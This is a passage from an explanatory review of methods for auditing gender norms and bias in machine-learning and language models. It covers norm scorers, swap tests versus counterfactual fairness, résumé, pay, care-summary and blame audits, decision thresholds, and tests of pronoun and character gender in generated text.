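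There is also no single correct scorer. Two equally accurate scorers can rank the same women differently, so Cheng, Mackey and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic framework rather than a unique metric. To check that their scorer had learned something people would recognise, they compared the weights it gave 600 words with how students at US universities had rated those words from feminine to masculine. The correlation was 0.68, which is decent evidence about the connotations of words but weaker evidence about what people expect of a female surgeon.

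A newer option is to have a language model score the texts, as in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini rated them from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine). This avoids training a scorer, but the ratings then reflect the gender norms GPT-4o-mini learned, which may not match those in the data under audit.

A more serious problem is that some gendered words describe the job. The scorer rated "computer" as slightly masculine, but an occupation model can reasonably use the word to recognise software engineers. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues therefore trained new scorers without the words that were significantly more common in an occupation among both its women and its men. About 40% of the vocabulary remained, and average accuracy fell to 61%.

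With word embeddings and post-processing, the norm measure fell from 0.85 to 0.60. With BERT, an early language model that interprets each word in its context, it fell from 0.46–0.48 to between −0.05 and 0.08. The paper concludes that the trends stay the same, which is fair for several of the simpler models but not for BERT. Perhaps BERT relied mainly on occupational vocabulary that happened to be gendered, or perhaps the weaker scorers could no longer detect what it was doing. Either way, the association nearly vanished in the study's most sophisticated model, so there is little reason to assume that it persists in current ones.

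### Tests on language models

Later researchers have mostly stopped using the norm scorer and instead rewrite the text themselves. Because the rewritten text describes the same career as the original, this avoids the differences in careers that can produce a correlation among real biographies.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 300 résumés and independently varied the name line, with its honorific and pronouns, and the descriptions of the candidate, such as "decisive" or "empathetic" and "technical lead" or "people manager". Four language models then estimated each candidate's salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

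Male-coded descriptions raised the average estimate by 1.0 to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and role when the name line was held fixed. A male name line raised it significantly in only four combinations when the descriptions were held fixed. The name line had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates in either role, so an auditor who changed only the name and pronouns could have passed that model, even though male-coded descriptions raised its average estimate by 1.0% in one role and 1.5% in the other.

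The models seem to have favoured masculine wording regardless of the gender of the name on the résumé. If they had penalised assertive women, as people who hold prescriptive norms often do, masculine wording should have helped women less than men. Its effect differed significantly by gender in only one of the eight cases, although a sample of 300 résumés could miss a small difference. The preference still disadvantages women if people describe them in feminine terms more often, as studies of recommendation letters have found.

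A language model generated the descriptions, and no human raters checked how gendered they seemed. "Technical lead" may also name a better-paid job than "people manager". In the larger experiment that these résumés came from, the gap still favoured male versions when both versions carried the same leadership phrase, and it was statistically clear in six of ten cases. The job-like phrases are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but names also differed in that comparison.

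A much larger penalty appears in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), by Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues. They gave seven models pairs of answers to interview questions for software engineers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one contained hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps". On a five-point scale the confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, which is 20% lower. (The abstract gives 25.6%, which is close to the gap as a share of the lower score.)

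Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Because the difference is so small, even a harsh penalty for hedging might produce only a slight gap between women's and men's average scores, and a group metric could easily miss it. The penalty would mostly affect people who hedge a lot, and many of them would be men. It is therefore a good example of what group averages hide, but a less clear example of gender bias.

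### How chatbots reply to woman-associated language

Norms of style can also affect the people who use a model, not just those it judges. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field of Johns Hopkins University took 427 real chatbot requests, 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. The woman-associated version had more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", while the man-associated version was more direct. GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model then answered both versions.

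Replies to the woman-associated versions were generally easier to read and used shorter words, though not every difference was significant in every model. The abstract also calls them shorter, but by word count this was significant only for GPT-4's emails. For GPT-4 the paper gives averages, which put the size of the effect in perspective:

| GPT-4's replies | Woman-associated request | Man-associated request |
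|---|---|---|
| Formality score, emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Formality score, job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| US school grade needed to read it, emails | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| US school grade needed to read it, job applications | 13.3 | 13.7 |

The formality score rises as a text uses more nouns and similar words relative to verbs and similar words. For resignation letters, the paper's text reports a significant difference in formality, but its table lists the difference as non-significant.

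The grade levels come from a second experiment, in which the requests also told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The name did not significantly affect any measure of complexity, but the style did for emails and job applications. The effects of style are consistent but small, at a third to half of a school grade, though Van Koevering and Field call them large. Plainer writing is also not obviously worse in an email.

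Some of the difference may come from text outside the documents, because the measures cover the whole reply. In the paper's example, the answer to "Let's compose an email together" opens with a friendly offer to help before the draft begins. Chatty sentences like that would lower the reply's grade level even if the email itself were identical.

Van Koevering and Field also tested whether the models were only mirroring the user's style. The complexity of a request never explained more than 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies, and usually explained far less. But most of that variation comes from users asking for different things, so the woman-associated style explains little of it too. The low percentages therefore don't show how much of the gap between the two styles is due to mirroring.

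The woman-associated rewrites were also somewhat exaggerated. Human raters gave them 3.35 on a five-point scale of realism, compared with 4.33 for the man-associated versions and 4.37 for real requests. One rewrite asks for a visa letter "if it's not too much trouble". Women's actual requests contain fewer such markers, so they may produce smaller effects.

It is still unclear whether readers would think less of the sender. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), Van Koevering told Human Resources Director that an AI judge had chosen the replies to man-associated requests most of the time. In the paper, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own replies. On competence, it rated 67 pairs as ties, preferred the man-associated reply in 25 and preferred the woman-associated reply in 11. The preference she described therefore holds only if ties are excluded.

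### When is a gendered cue a legitimate predictor?

Cheng, Mackey and colleagues start by assuming that a fair occupation model should show no association with gender norms. Their own example of "computer" is a reason to relax that assumption, because almost anything relevant to a mostly male job will be more common in men's biographies. A model forbidden to use such information could not recognise the women in that job either.

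Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, draw the line with the help of US employment law, which lets an employer defend a disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria. They split the effect of gender on a résumé's score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and address. Separating their effects matters because they can cancel out. Suppose women's qualifications raise their average score by three points and the model's use of their names lowers it by three. Women and men then have the same average score, so comparing averages doesn't show that the model is marking women down for their names.

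Yu and colleagues estimated the parts using 60,800 artificial résumés that follow US population statistics, because real résumés rarely record gender. The estimates depend on which variables are treated as qualifications, and they acknowledge that other choices are plausible. Counting years of experience as a qualification is debatable, because gender norms can affect how much experience a person has, just as they may have affected the career breaks in the promotion case.

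Cheng, Mackey and colleagues tried to identify relevant words from the data, by counting a word as relevant if it was more common in an occupation among both women and men. This works for "computer". It would also count "decisive" as relevant if surgeons of both genders used the word more than other people, even if they did so only because surgery has long rewarded those who sound like the men who ran it. A word's frequency in an occupation doesn't show that it has anything to do with doing the job well.

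The same cue can also be fair in one job and unfair in another. Kharchenko and colleagues note that hedging is valuable in scientific writing, where it shows how far the evidence goes, but that interviewers often hear it as uncertainty. In their test, hedging gave no information about knowledge, because the hedged and unhedged answers had the same content. In a real interview it might give some, and a confident manner could be part of the work in a job that consists of briefing clients. An employer who wants a model to use such a cue needs evidence that people who hedge in interviews do the job less well. Ratings from managers who dislike hedging would not provide that evidence, because they would already reflect the norm.

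## What does an audit learn by changing only the gender in a prompt?

Several of the résumé experiments described above changed only a name or a pronoun in the text. These are swap tests, in which the auditor changes only the gender in an input and compares the outputs. A swap test requires no labels, so a gender norm in the labels cannot distort it. Researchers often justify swap tests by appealing to counterfactual fairness, a more demanding idea, but the same model can pass one and fail the other.

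### How counterfactual fairness differs from a swap test

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a woman, the definition is

P(Ŷ with A ← woman | X = x, A = woman) = P(Ŷ with A ← man | X = x, A = woman),

for every possible output Ŷ. X is everything else recorded about her, and "A ← man" means that the calculation sets her gender to "man". Both sides describe the same woman. The right-hand side needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how gender and unobserved background factors, U, produce what is in X. Anything that gender affects has to change along with it.

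Suppose childcare norms in some country reduce every woman's work experience by two years. In the causal model, years of experience are X = U − 2 for women and X = U for men, where U stands for background factors. A woman with eight years of experience applies for a job. To calculate the experience she would have had as a man, we first infer her background factors (U = 10), then set her gender to "man", which gives ten years. A swap test would change "she" to "he" and leave the eight years as they are.

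| Model | As written: woman, 8 years | Swap test: man, 8 years | Counterfactual: man, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one point per year | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Scores one point per year, plus two for women | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The first model passes the swap test but violates counterfactual fairness, and the second does the reverse. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Suppose members of one racial group prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, while aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone never uses race, yet it charges that group more. Adding race to the formula can remove the unfairness.

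Nobody can observe what this woman would have been like as a man, so the result depends on the equations, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge are a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the user must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Auditors rarely have such equations for a language model that reads free text, so they edit the text instead. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) cites Kusner and colleagues' definition but explains it as changing gender "while keeping all else the same", which is a swap test.

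### Running a swap test

The auditor starts with a set of texts and makes two versions of each that differ only in gender. This is difficult because words that indicate gender also carry other information. A first name can suggest race, age or class, so an audit that used only two names might measure a reaction to those particular names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of gender and ethnic group, and used each name on at most 12 résumés. They also checked honorifics, since "Mrs" indicates marriage as well as gender. Writing "Mrs" instead of "Ms" significantly changed the salary gap in only one of the five models they tested, GPT-3.5, by about $500.

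The model then answers the same question about each version separately. If it compares two candidates side by side or chooses from a list of answers, their order can affect the result, so the auditor should repeat the question with the order reversed.

Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) sent 9,450 requests twice to Jev, a commercial model, and the model's top answer changed for 135 of them (1.4%). An auditor who has not measured this noise could mistake it for an effect of gender. Random changes favour women about as often as men, so they largely cancel out in an average over many pairs, but they inflate any count of changed answers.

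For each pair i, the auditor computes

dᵢ = score for the woman's version − score for the man's version.

If the model answered each version several times, each score is the average over those answers. The mean of all the dᵢ estimates the effect of the swap. Differences between careers cancel because both versions in a pair describe the same career.

The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n, assumes that the n pairs are independent, but they often aren't. Discrim-Eval, which Tamkin and colleagues published with *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), contains 70 yes-or-no decisions, each repeated for people of nine ages and five races. That gives 3,150 pairs of a woman and a man, but only 70 distinct decisions. Havinga therefore averages the differences within each decision and calculates the uncertainty from the 70 averages.

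Some answers cannot be scored, for example because the model refused. Keita and colleagues drop a comparison if either answer is unusable, which keeps the pairs matched. But refusing more often for one gender is also a difference in treatment, so an audit should report refusals separately.

### Hiring audits give different answers for interviews and pay

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs in the US. For each ad, they invented candidates with the same education and work history but different names, and asked 13 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Every model judged 48,048 pairs of candidates, each with one man and one woman.

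Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so the gap in men's favour was (1,750 − 827)/48,048, or 1.9 percentage points. The swap changed the decision in 5.4% of pairs, nearly three times the gap, because many changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Particular names may have caused some of the changes.

Ten of the other 12 models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that post-training caused it. The later models' tendency to favour women is well supported. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that Rozado found it in nearly all of 22 models. The reversal is less certain, because GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the audit. Gao and colleagues did not test the post-training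 explanation by comparing any model before and after post-training.

Pay estimates, by contrast, favoured men. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, with 2,484 résumés, all five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8%. Those versions also used more masculine wording, but when the wording was the same, a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter still estimated salaries 1.5% higher for résumés with male name lines. In Gao and colleagues' audit, however, a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points.

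*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one set of experiments. Given the same résumé, models were more likely to hire a woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. One possible explanation, which none of these studies tested, is that post-training has taught models not to turn women down, while their pay estimates still follow the wages in their training data. An auditor would conclude that such a model favours women if they checked only interview decisions, or men if they checked only pay.

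### Omissions in summaries of care records

Rickman took 617 records that social workers in London had written about older people's care needs and used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped version of each. Four models, two of them from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma), then summarised both versions.

Rickman compared the summaries using software that rates how positive a text is. The software may itself react to gender, so Rickman first tested three such tools on the original records and their gender-swapped versions. One tool rated the two versions significantly differently, and Rickman discarded it.

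Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, but the word counts suggest that this was because they mentioned women's health problems less often. An auditor who looked only at sentiment could mistake this for a bias in women's favour. Gemma used 15,065 terms for physical health in men's summaries and 14,391 in women's, a difference of about 5%. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex", usually about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one case, the summary about a man said he had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary of the same record about a woman mentioned only health complications. The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the differences came mainly from leaving out details about women.

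Rickman warns that women could receive less care if staff relied on such summaries. The study did not measure care decisions, and a 5% difference in vocabulary might not affect many of them. Individual omissions are more worrying, because a care manager who does not know about a woman's delirium may misjudge how urgently she needs help.

### Whose gender changed?

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMA-Bench, which applies a swap test to moral judgement. In each of its 1,298 scenarios, the narrator has done something wrong, such as secretly spending money that a couple had set aside for their beehives, and asks for the model's opinion. Each scenario has a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Ten models answered each version once, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies.

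In conflicts between partners, the replies put the full blame on male narrators an average of 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 90% for men and 68% for women. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the average gap was 6 points.

The scoring model could see the narrator's gender in many replies, so its own bias might have contributed to the gap. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, which agreed on the direction of 97.5% of the differences, but the two models could share a bias. Their check with human readers is more convincing. Three people compared 200 pairs of replies without being told the narrator's gender, and the direction of Gemini's blame scores matched their majority view 78% of the time.

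The 23-point gap can reflect the partner's gender as well as the narrator's, because the partner scenarios change both to keep each couple heterosexual. They compare a man who wrongs a woman with a woman who wrongs a man. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the two effects. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each with all four combinations of genders. Four models then judged the poster. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds that the poster was blamed by 9 to 52%, depending on the model, while making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

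Changing one person's gender can turn a heterosexual couple into a same-sex one, which might also affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues tested all four gender combinations and found no significant effect of whether the two people had the same gender. Much of the 23-point gap in GAMA-Bench may therefore reflect protectiveness towards the woman rather than harshness towards the man. The public scenarios fit this explanation because they leave the other person's gender unstated and show a much smaller gap, although they also describe different conduct.

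### From scores to decisions

When software acts on a model's answers, a difference in scores matters most if it changes what the software does. Havinga tested six "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each possible answer so that an application can act on the most likely one. The models answered the Discrim-Eval questions about women, men and non-binary people, in which "yes" meant granting a benefit such as a loan, a transplant or a visa.

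Discrim-Eval measures differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Five of the six models gave women significantly more favourable answers than men, by 0.05 to 0.10. An increase of 0.10 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but raises a probability of 90% only to 90.9%. The same five models favoured non-binary people over men by up to 0.21.

Such a shift changes a decision only if the case is close enough to the cut-off. If the application accepts anything above 50%, an increase of 0.10 in log-odds raises 49% for a man to 51.5% for a woman, turning a refusal into an acceptance. A case at 40% rises to 42% and is still refused. In Havinga's test, changing a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of the 3,150 decisions (about 1 to 3.5%), depending on the model. Most of the changes favoured women, though one model changed more decisions in men's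 favour.

A cut-off can also magnify a slight preference. Havinga asked the models to guess whether a girl or a boy had written each of eight children's phrases that contained no hint of gender. One model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy". But when it had to choose, it answered "girl" in 89% of the answers that named either one. A preference is magnified in the same way when a model makes every nurse in its stories a woman.

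The makers of these models advise applications to act only on confident answers. For yes-or-no questions, Havinga measured confidence as 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the preferred answer, and required at least 0.5, so p had to be at least 75%. Changing the gender in a prompt would therefore have to raise the probability of "yes" from 25% or less to 75% or more to turn a confident "no" into a confident "yes". That is an increase of at least 2.2 in log-odds, more than 20 times the average effect for women. Such a reversal happened only once across all six models.

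This threshold does not remove every unequal outcome. If a woman's application scores 76% and an identical one from a man scores 74%, the software might approve hers at once and send his for human review. An audit that counted only reversed decisions would miss the difference.

### What a swap test misses

A swap test cannot detect a norm that the model applies to everyone. For example, a model that penalises career breaks equally for men and women passes, and so does one that marks down anyone who hedges in an interview.

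Identical outputs can also be wrong for one gender. A model that learned the signs of a heart attack mainly from male patients might misread a woman's symptoms in the same way whether the notes used "he" or "she".

Different outputs, however, may both be appropriate. Some heart conditions are more common in one sex, so a doctor might reasonably rank the possible diagnoses differently for a man and a woman with the same symptoms. To address this, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in 50 real patients' notes and compared GPT-4o's suggestions with an outside standard, the diagnoses the patients had received by the time they left hospital. A difference in accuracy is easier to interpret than a difference in wording. But each diagnosis was made for a patient of a particular sex, so it is a less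 certain standard for the swapped version.

The risk of injury is unlikely to explain most of the difference in blame that Si and colleagues found. Because men are on average more able to cause injury, a model might reasonably respond more severely to a man who pushes his girlfriend than to a woman who pushes her boyfriend, and the gap in punitive words was largest for minor violence. But the gap in full blame was 19 points for minor violence and 21 for financial control, where physical strength matters much less.

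Auditors often leave such cases out. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because the swapped versions would not have described comparable situations. This made the remaining comparisons cleaner but also removed some of the records in which a poor summary could do a woman the most harm.

### Can the same person have another gender?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal models of fairness misdescribe what sex is. These models have one variable for sex and others for what it affects, such as the subject a person chooses to study. They assume that we could change one link between these variables and leave everything else as it was. They also treat sex as a trait that a person simply has and that then causes social effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are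 part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society.

They compare sex with religion. A causal model might treat being Catholic as a cause of attending Mass, but Mass is part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can stop attending, but if nobody attended, Catholicism would be a different religion, and we could not use the model to predict how people would treat its members.

Another of their examples concerns an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the usual sense, since earlobes have no social meaning. Rejecting women is wrong in a distinctive way because of the expectations and disadvantages that come with being a woman. A model that removes those expectations and disadvantages to isolate the effect of sex therefore leaves out the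 reason for measuring that effect.

This is a serious problem for the calculation about work experience. The equation X = U − 2 assumes that the childcare norm is separate from being a woman, so that we can remove it to find the man she would have been. If the norm is part of what being a woman means in her country, "the same person, but a man" may not describe any particular person.

The scope of the objection depends on which norms are part of the category, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no test for this. A general expectation that women will look after children is more plausibly part of the category than one woman's two years at home, since she could have kept working and still been a woman. They accept that individuals vary in this way, but reply that causal models are supposed to describe how society works in general, and that at that level the norm and the category cannot be separated.

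A defender of swap tests can answer that the tests need no counterfactual person, because the auditor gives the model two real texts and measures how the output changes with a signal such as "she" or "Mr". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that such an experiment is possible. In their example, an experimenter could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, then observe the decision. Keita and colleagues interpret their results in this limited way, as sensitivity to the cues they changed rather than the isolated effect of gender.

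The answer is convincing, but only for that limited claim. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also criticise most interpretations of traditional audit studies, and their objection applies again if someone treats the gap in a swap test as the whole effect of being a woman. The auditor must also decide which words signal gender. Names and pronouns are obvious choices, but "people manager" and a career break are harder to classify. If gender consists partly of norms, no neutral boundary separates the gender in a résumé from the rest of its contents. The auditor's choice of boundary can change the result, as it did for GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates.

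## How are gender norms measured in stories, images and other free-form outputs?

A swap test needs an input that mentions someone's gender. When a user asks only for a story about a surgeon, gender appears only in the output, so the auditor has nothing to swap. Auditors of stories, images and other free-form outputs therefore measure which gender a model assigns when the prompt gives none, and how the model portrays women and men. A story can make its surgeon a woman and still reproduce gender norms by portraying her as notably gentle and self-effacing.

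### Pronouns with a correct answer

Early tests of assignment used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 such sentences covering 40 occupations. An invented example is "The carpenter thanked the receptionist because she had found the keys." Here "she" is the receptionist, because people are thanked for helping. If "he" replaces "she", the answer stays the same but goes against the stereotype. In a second type of sentence, grammar alone gives the answer, as in "The carpenter met the receptionist and asked her for a form." A system passes if, for both types, it is as accurate on sentences that go against the stereotype as on those that match it.

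All three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested failed, scoring an average of 21.1 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale when the correct answer went against the stereotype. On the first type of sentence, the best system scored 76.0 when the answer matched the stereotype and 49.4 when it did not. A separate paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), introduced a similar test called Winogender and found that systems' errors correlated with the real share of women in each occupation.

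Each sentence in these tests has a correct answer, so auditors don't have to decide how many receptionists should be women. But the tests cover only a narrow skill, and Zhao and colleagues warn that passing them does not prove a system is unbiased. Failing is also weak evidence of how a system handles ordinary text, which usually contains more clues. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard collection of news and other documents, the best system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

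### Guessing who wrote a phrase

A newer test gives the model a phrase and asks it to imagine the writer. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, used 20 pairs of phrases in the style of young schoolchildren. In one pair, the favourite toy is a doll in one phrase and a Superman figure in the other. Three pairs were controls that stated the writer's gender. Ten models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and June 2026, received each phrase ten times in separate chats and gave a name, age and gender for the writer.

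The researchers coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5. The inclusivity index of a phrase is the average distance between the model's answers and the stereotypical answer:

I = mean of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|.

Suppose a model attributes the doll phrase to a girl eight times, a boy once and a non-binary child once. The stereotypical answer, a girl, is coded as 1, so the distance is 0 for each of the eight girls, 1 for the boy and 0.5 for the non-binary child. The index is the average distance, I = 1.5/10 = 0.15. An index of 0 means that the model always followed the stereotype. I_F is the average index over the feminine phrases, and I_M is the average over the masculine ones.

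The published results are tests of whether I_F and I_M differ. The last column below follows from them because the overall share of girls equals 0.5 + (I_M − I_F)/2, counting each non-binary writer as half a girl.

| Model | I_F | I_M | Significant difference? | Share of girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | No | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | No | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | Yes, I_M higher | 61% |
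| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | Yes, I_F higher | 35% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | Yes, I_M higher | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | No | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | No | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | Yes, I_F higher | 36% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | Yes, I_F higher | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | No | 50% |

The direction of the asymmetry varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 gave masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys, as three older GPT models had done in a 2024 study by Fulgu and Capraro. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did the reverse, and Qwen never gave a masculine phrase to a girl. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is fragile because it is not statistically significant without the control phrases.

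As the formula for the share of girls shows, the difference between the two indices measures whether a model tilts towards girls or boys overall, not how much it stereotypes. A model that gave every doll to a girl and every Superman figure to a boy would score 0 on both indices, so the difference would also be 0. Grok came closest to this, with the lowest average index of the ten models and therefore the most stereotyped output, yet it passed the test for asymmetry. An audit should report both the difference and the average.

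In a second study, Bolzoni and Capraro asked the models to rate whether it is morally acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They ran each version of the question 50 times.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
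| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

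Every significant gap showed models rating the abuse or torture of a man as more acceptable than that of a woman. Six models showed this gap for abuse, and Mistral Small 4 showed it only for torture. The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that abuse may produce the larger gap because people associate it with violence against women.

A model's result in one study does not predict its result in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tilted towards girls in the phrase test and Qwen towards boys, but both strongly objected only to abusing a woman. GPT-5.5 was balanced on the phrases but had gaps of more than four points on both forms of violence. Eight of the ten models showed a significant asymmetry in at least one study.

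The three models with no gap in the second study gave the same extreme answer every time, either total rejection or total acceptance. A gap cannot appear in such answers, so they are weak evidence of equal treatment in less extreme cases. The averages also leave out refusals, all of which concerned female victims. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of 50 times when asked about abusing a woman and never when asked about abusing a man. If a refusal expresses stronger disapproval than a low rating, the true gap is larger than the gap in the table.

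Asking a model the same question fifty times measures how consistently it answers that question, not how it would answer a reworded one. Claude Fable 5's 0.1-point difference on torture is statistically significant mainly because its answers hardly varied. The phrase test has less of this problem because it compares 20 different phrases of each kind.

### Counting characters in stories

The most direct way to measure how a model assigns gender is to count the characters of each gender in its stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) used stories about talking animals, partly because human authors stereotype animal characters even more than human ones. Six models continued a line in which an animal says, "I must go to the river", with "river" sometimes replaced by "farm", "kitchen" or "store". The researchers also varied the animal and the randomness of the output, and collected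 23,800 continuations.

They then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. For comparison, they used 1,327 continuations that readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, had written for an earlier survey. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Writer | "He" | "She" | "It", "they" or no pronoun | "She" as a share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
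| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |
| All six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 5% |
| Human respondents | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |

Female characters were very rare in the animal stories. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were female, and more than half of all the female characters were cats. In stories about human workers, by contrast, Menz et al. and Chen et al. found that recent models often write a higher share of women than the actual workforce has. Gender counts from one kind of story therefore don't reliably predict those from another.

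Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. That figure is somewhat too high, because people saw only the river version of the prompt. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, about a fifth of the rate in people's stories. The models also wrote fewer male animals in those stories than people did (31.6% against 39.8%). Their male bias is clear only among the animals they gave a gender.

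The paper's title refers to its main argument, that a preference for neutral language hides and worsens the erasure of female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls it a hypothesis that companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias, because outsiders cannot inspect most of these models. The table gives the argument mixed support. If neutral wording mainly displaced female characters, the most neutral models should have the smallest share of "she" among gendered animals. Mistral fits that pattern, but OLMo 3 is the most neutral model and comes closest to the human share. "It" is also the ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half the human respondents avoided "he" and "she" too.

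The result therefore depends on the denominator. OLMo 3 and GPT-4o wrote female characters about equally often when all stories are counted, but OLMo 3 was far more balanced when only gendered characters are counted. Some audits instead divide by a population figure. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) computes a representation ratio, which is a group's share of the characters divided by its share in the US census. The median ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10, so they appeared a tenth as often as the census figures would imply.

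### Measuring how a text portrays someone

Studies of portrayal often start with agency and communion, the two kinds of language that differed between bedtime stories for sons and daughters. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) applied these categories to reference letters in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They asked ChatGPT for letters about a 22-year-old student. The letter for Kelly praised her teamwork and called her a "well-liked member" of the community, while the letter for Joseph called him a "natural leader".

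To find words that distinguish men's letters from women's, they used an odds ratio:

OR = [m/(M − m)] / [f/(F − f)],

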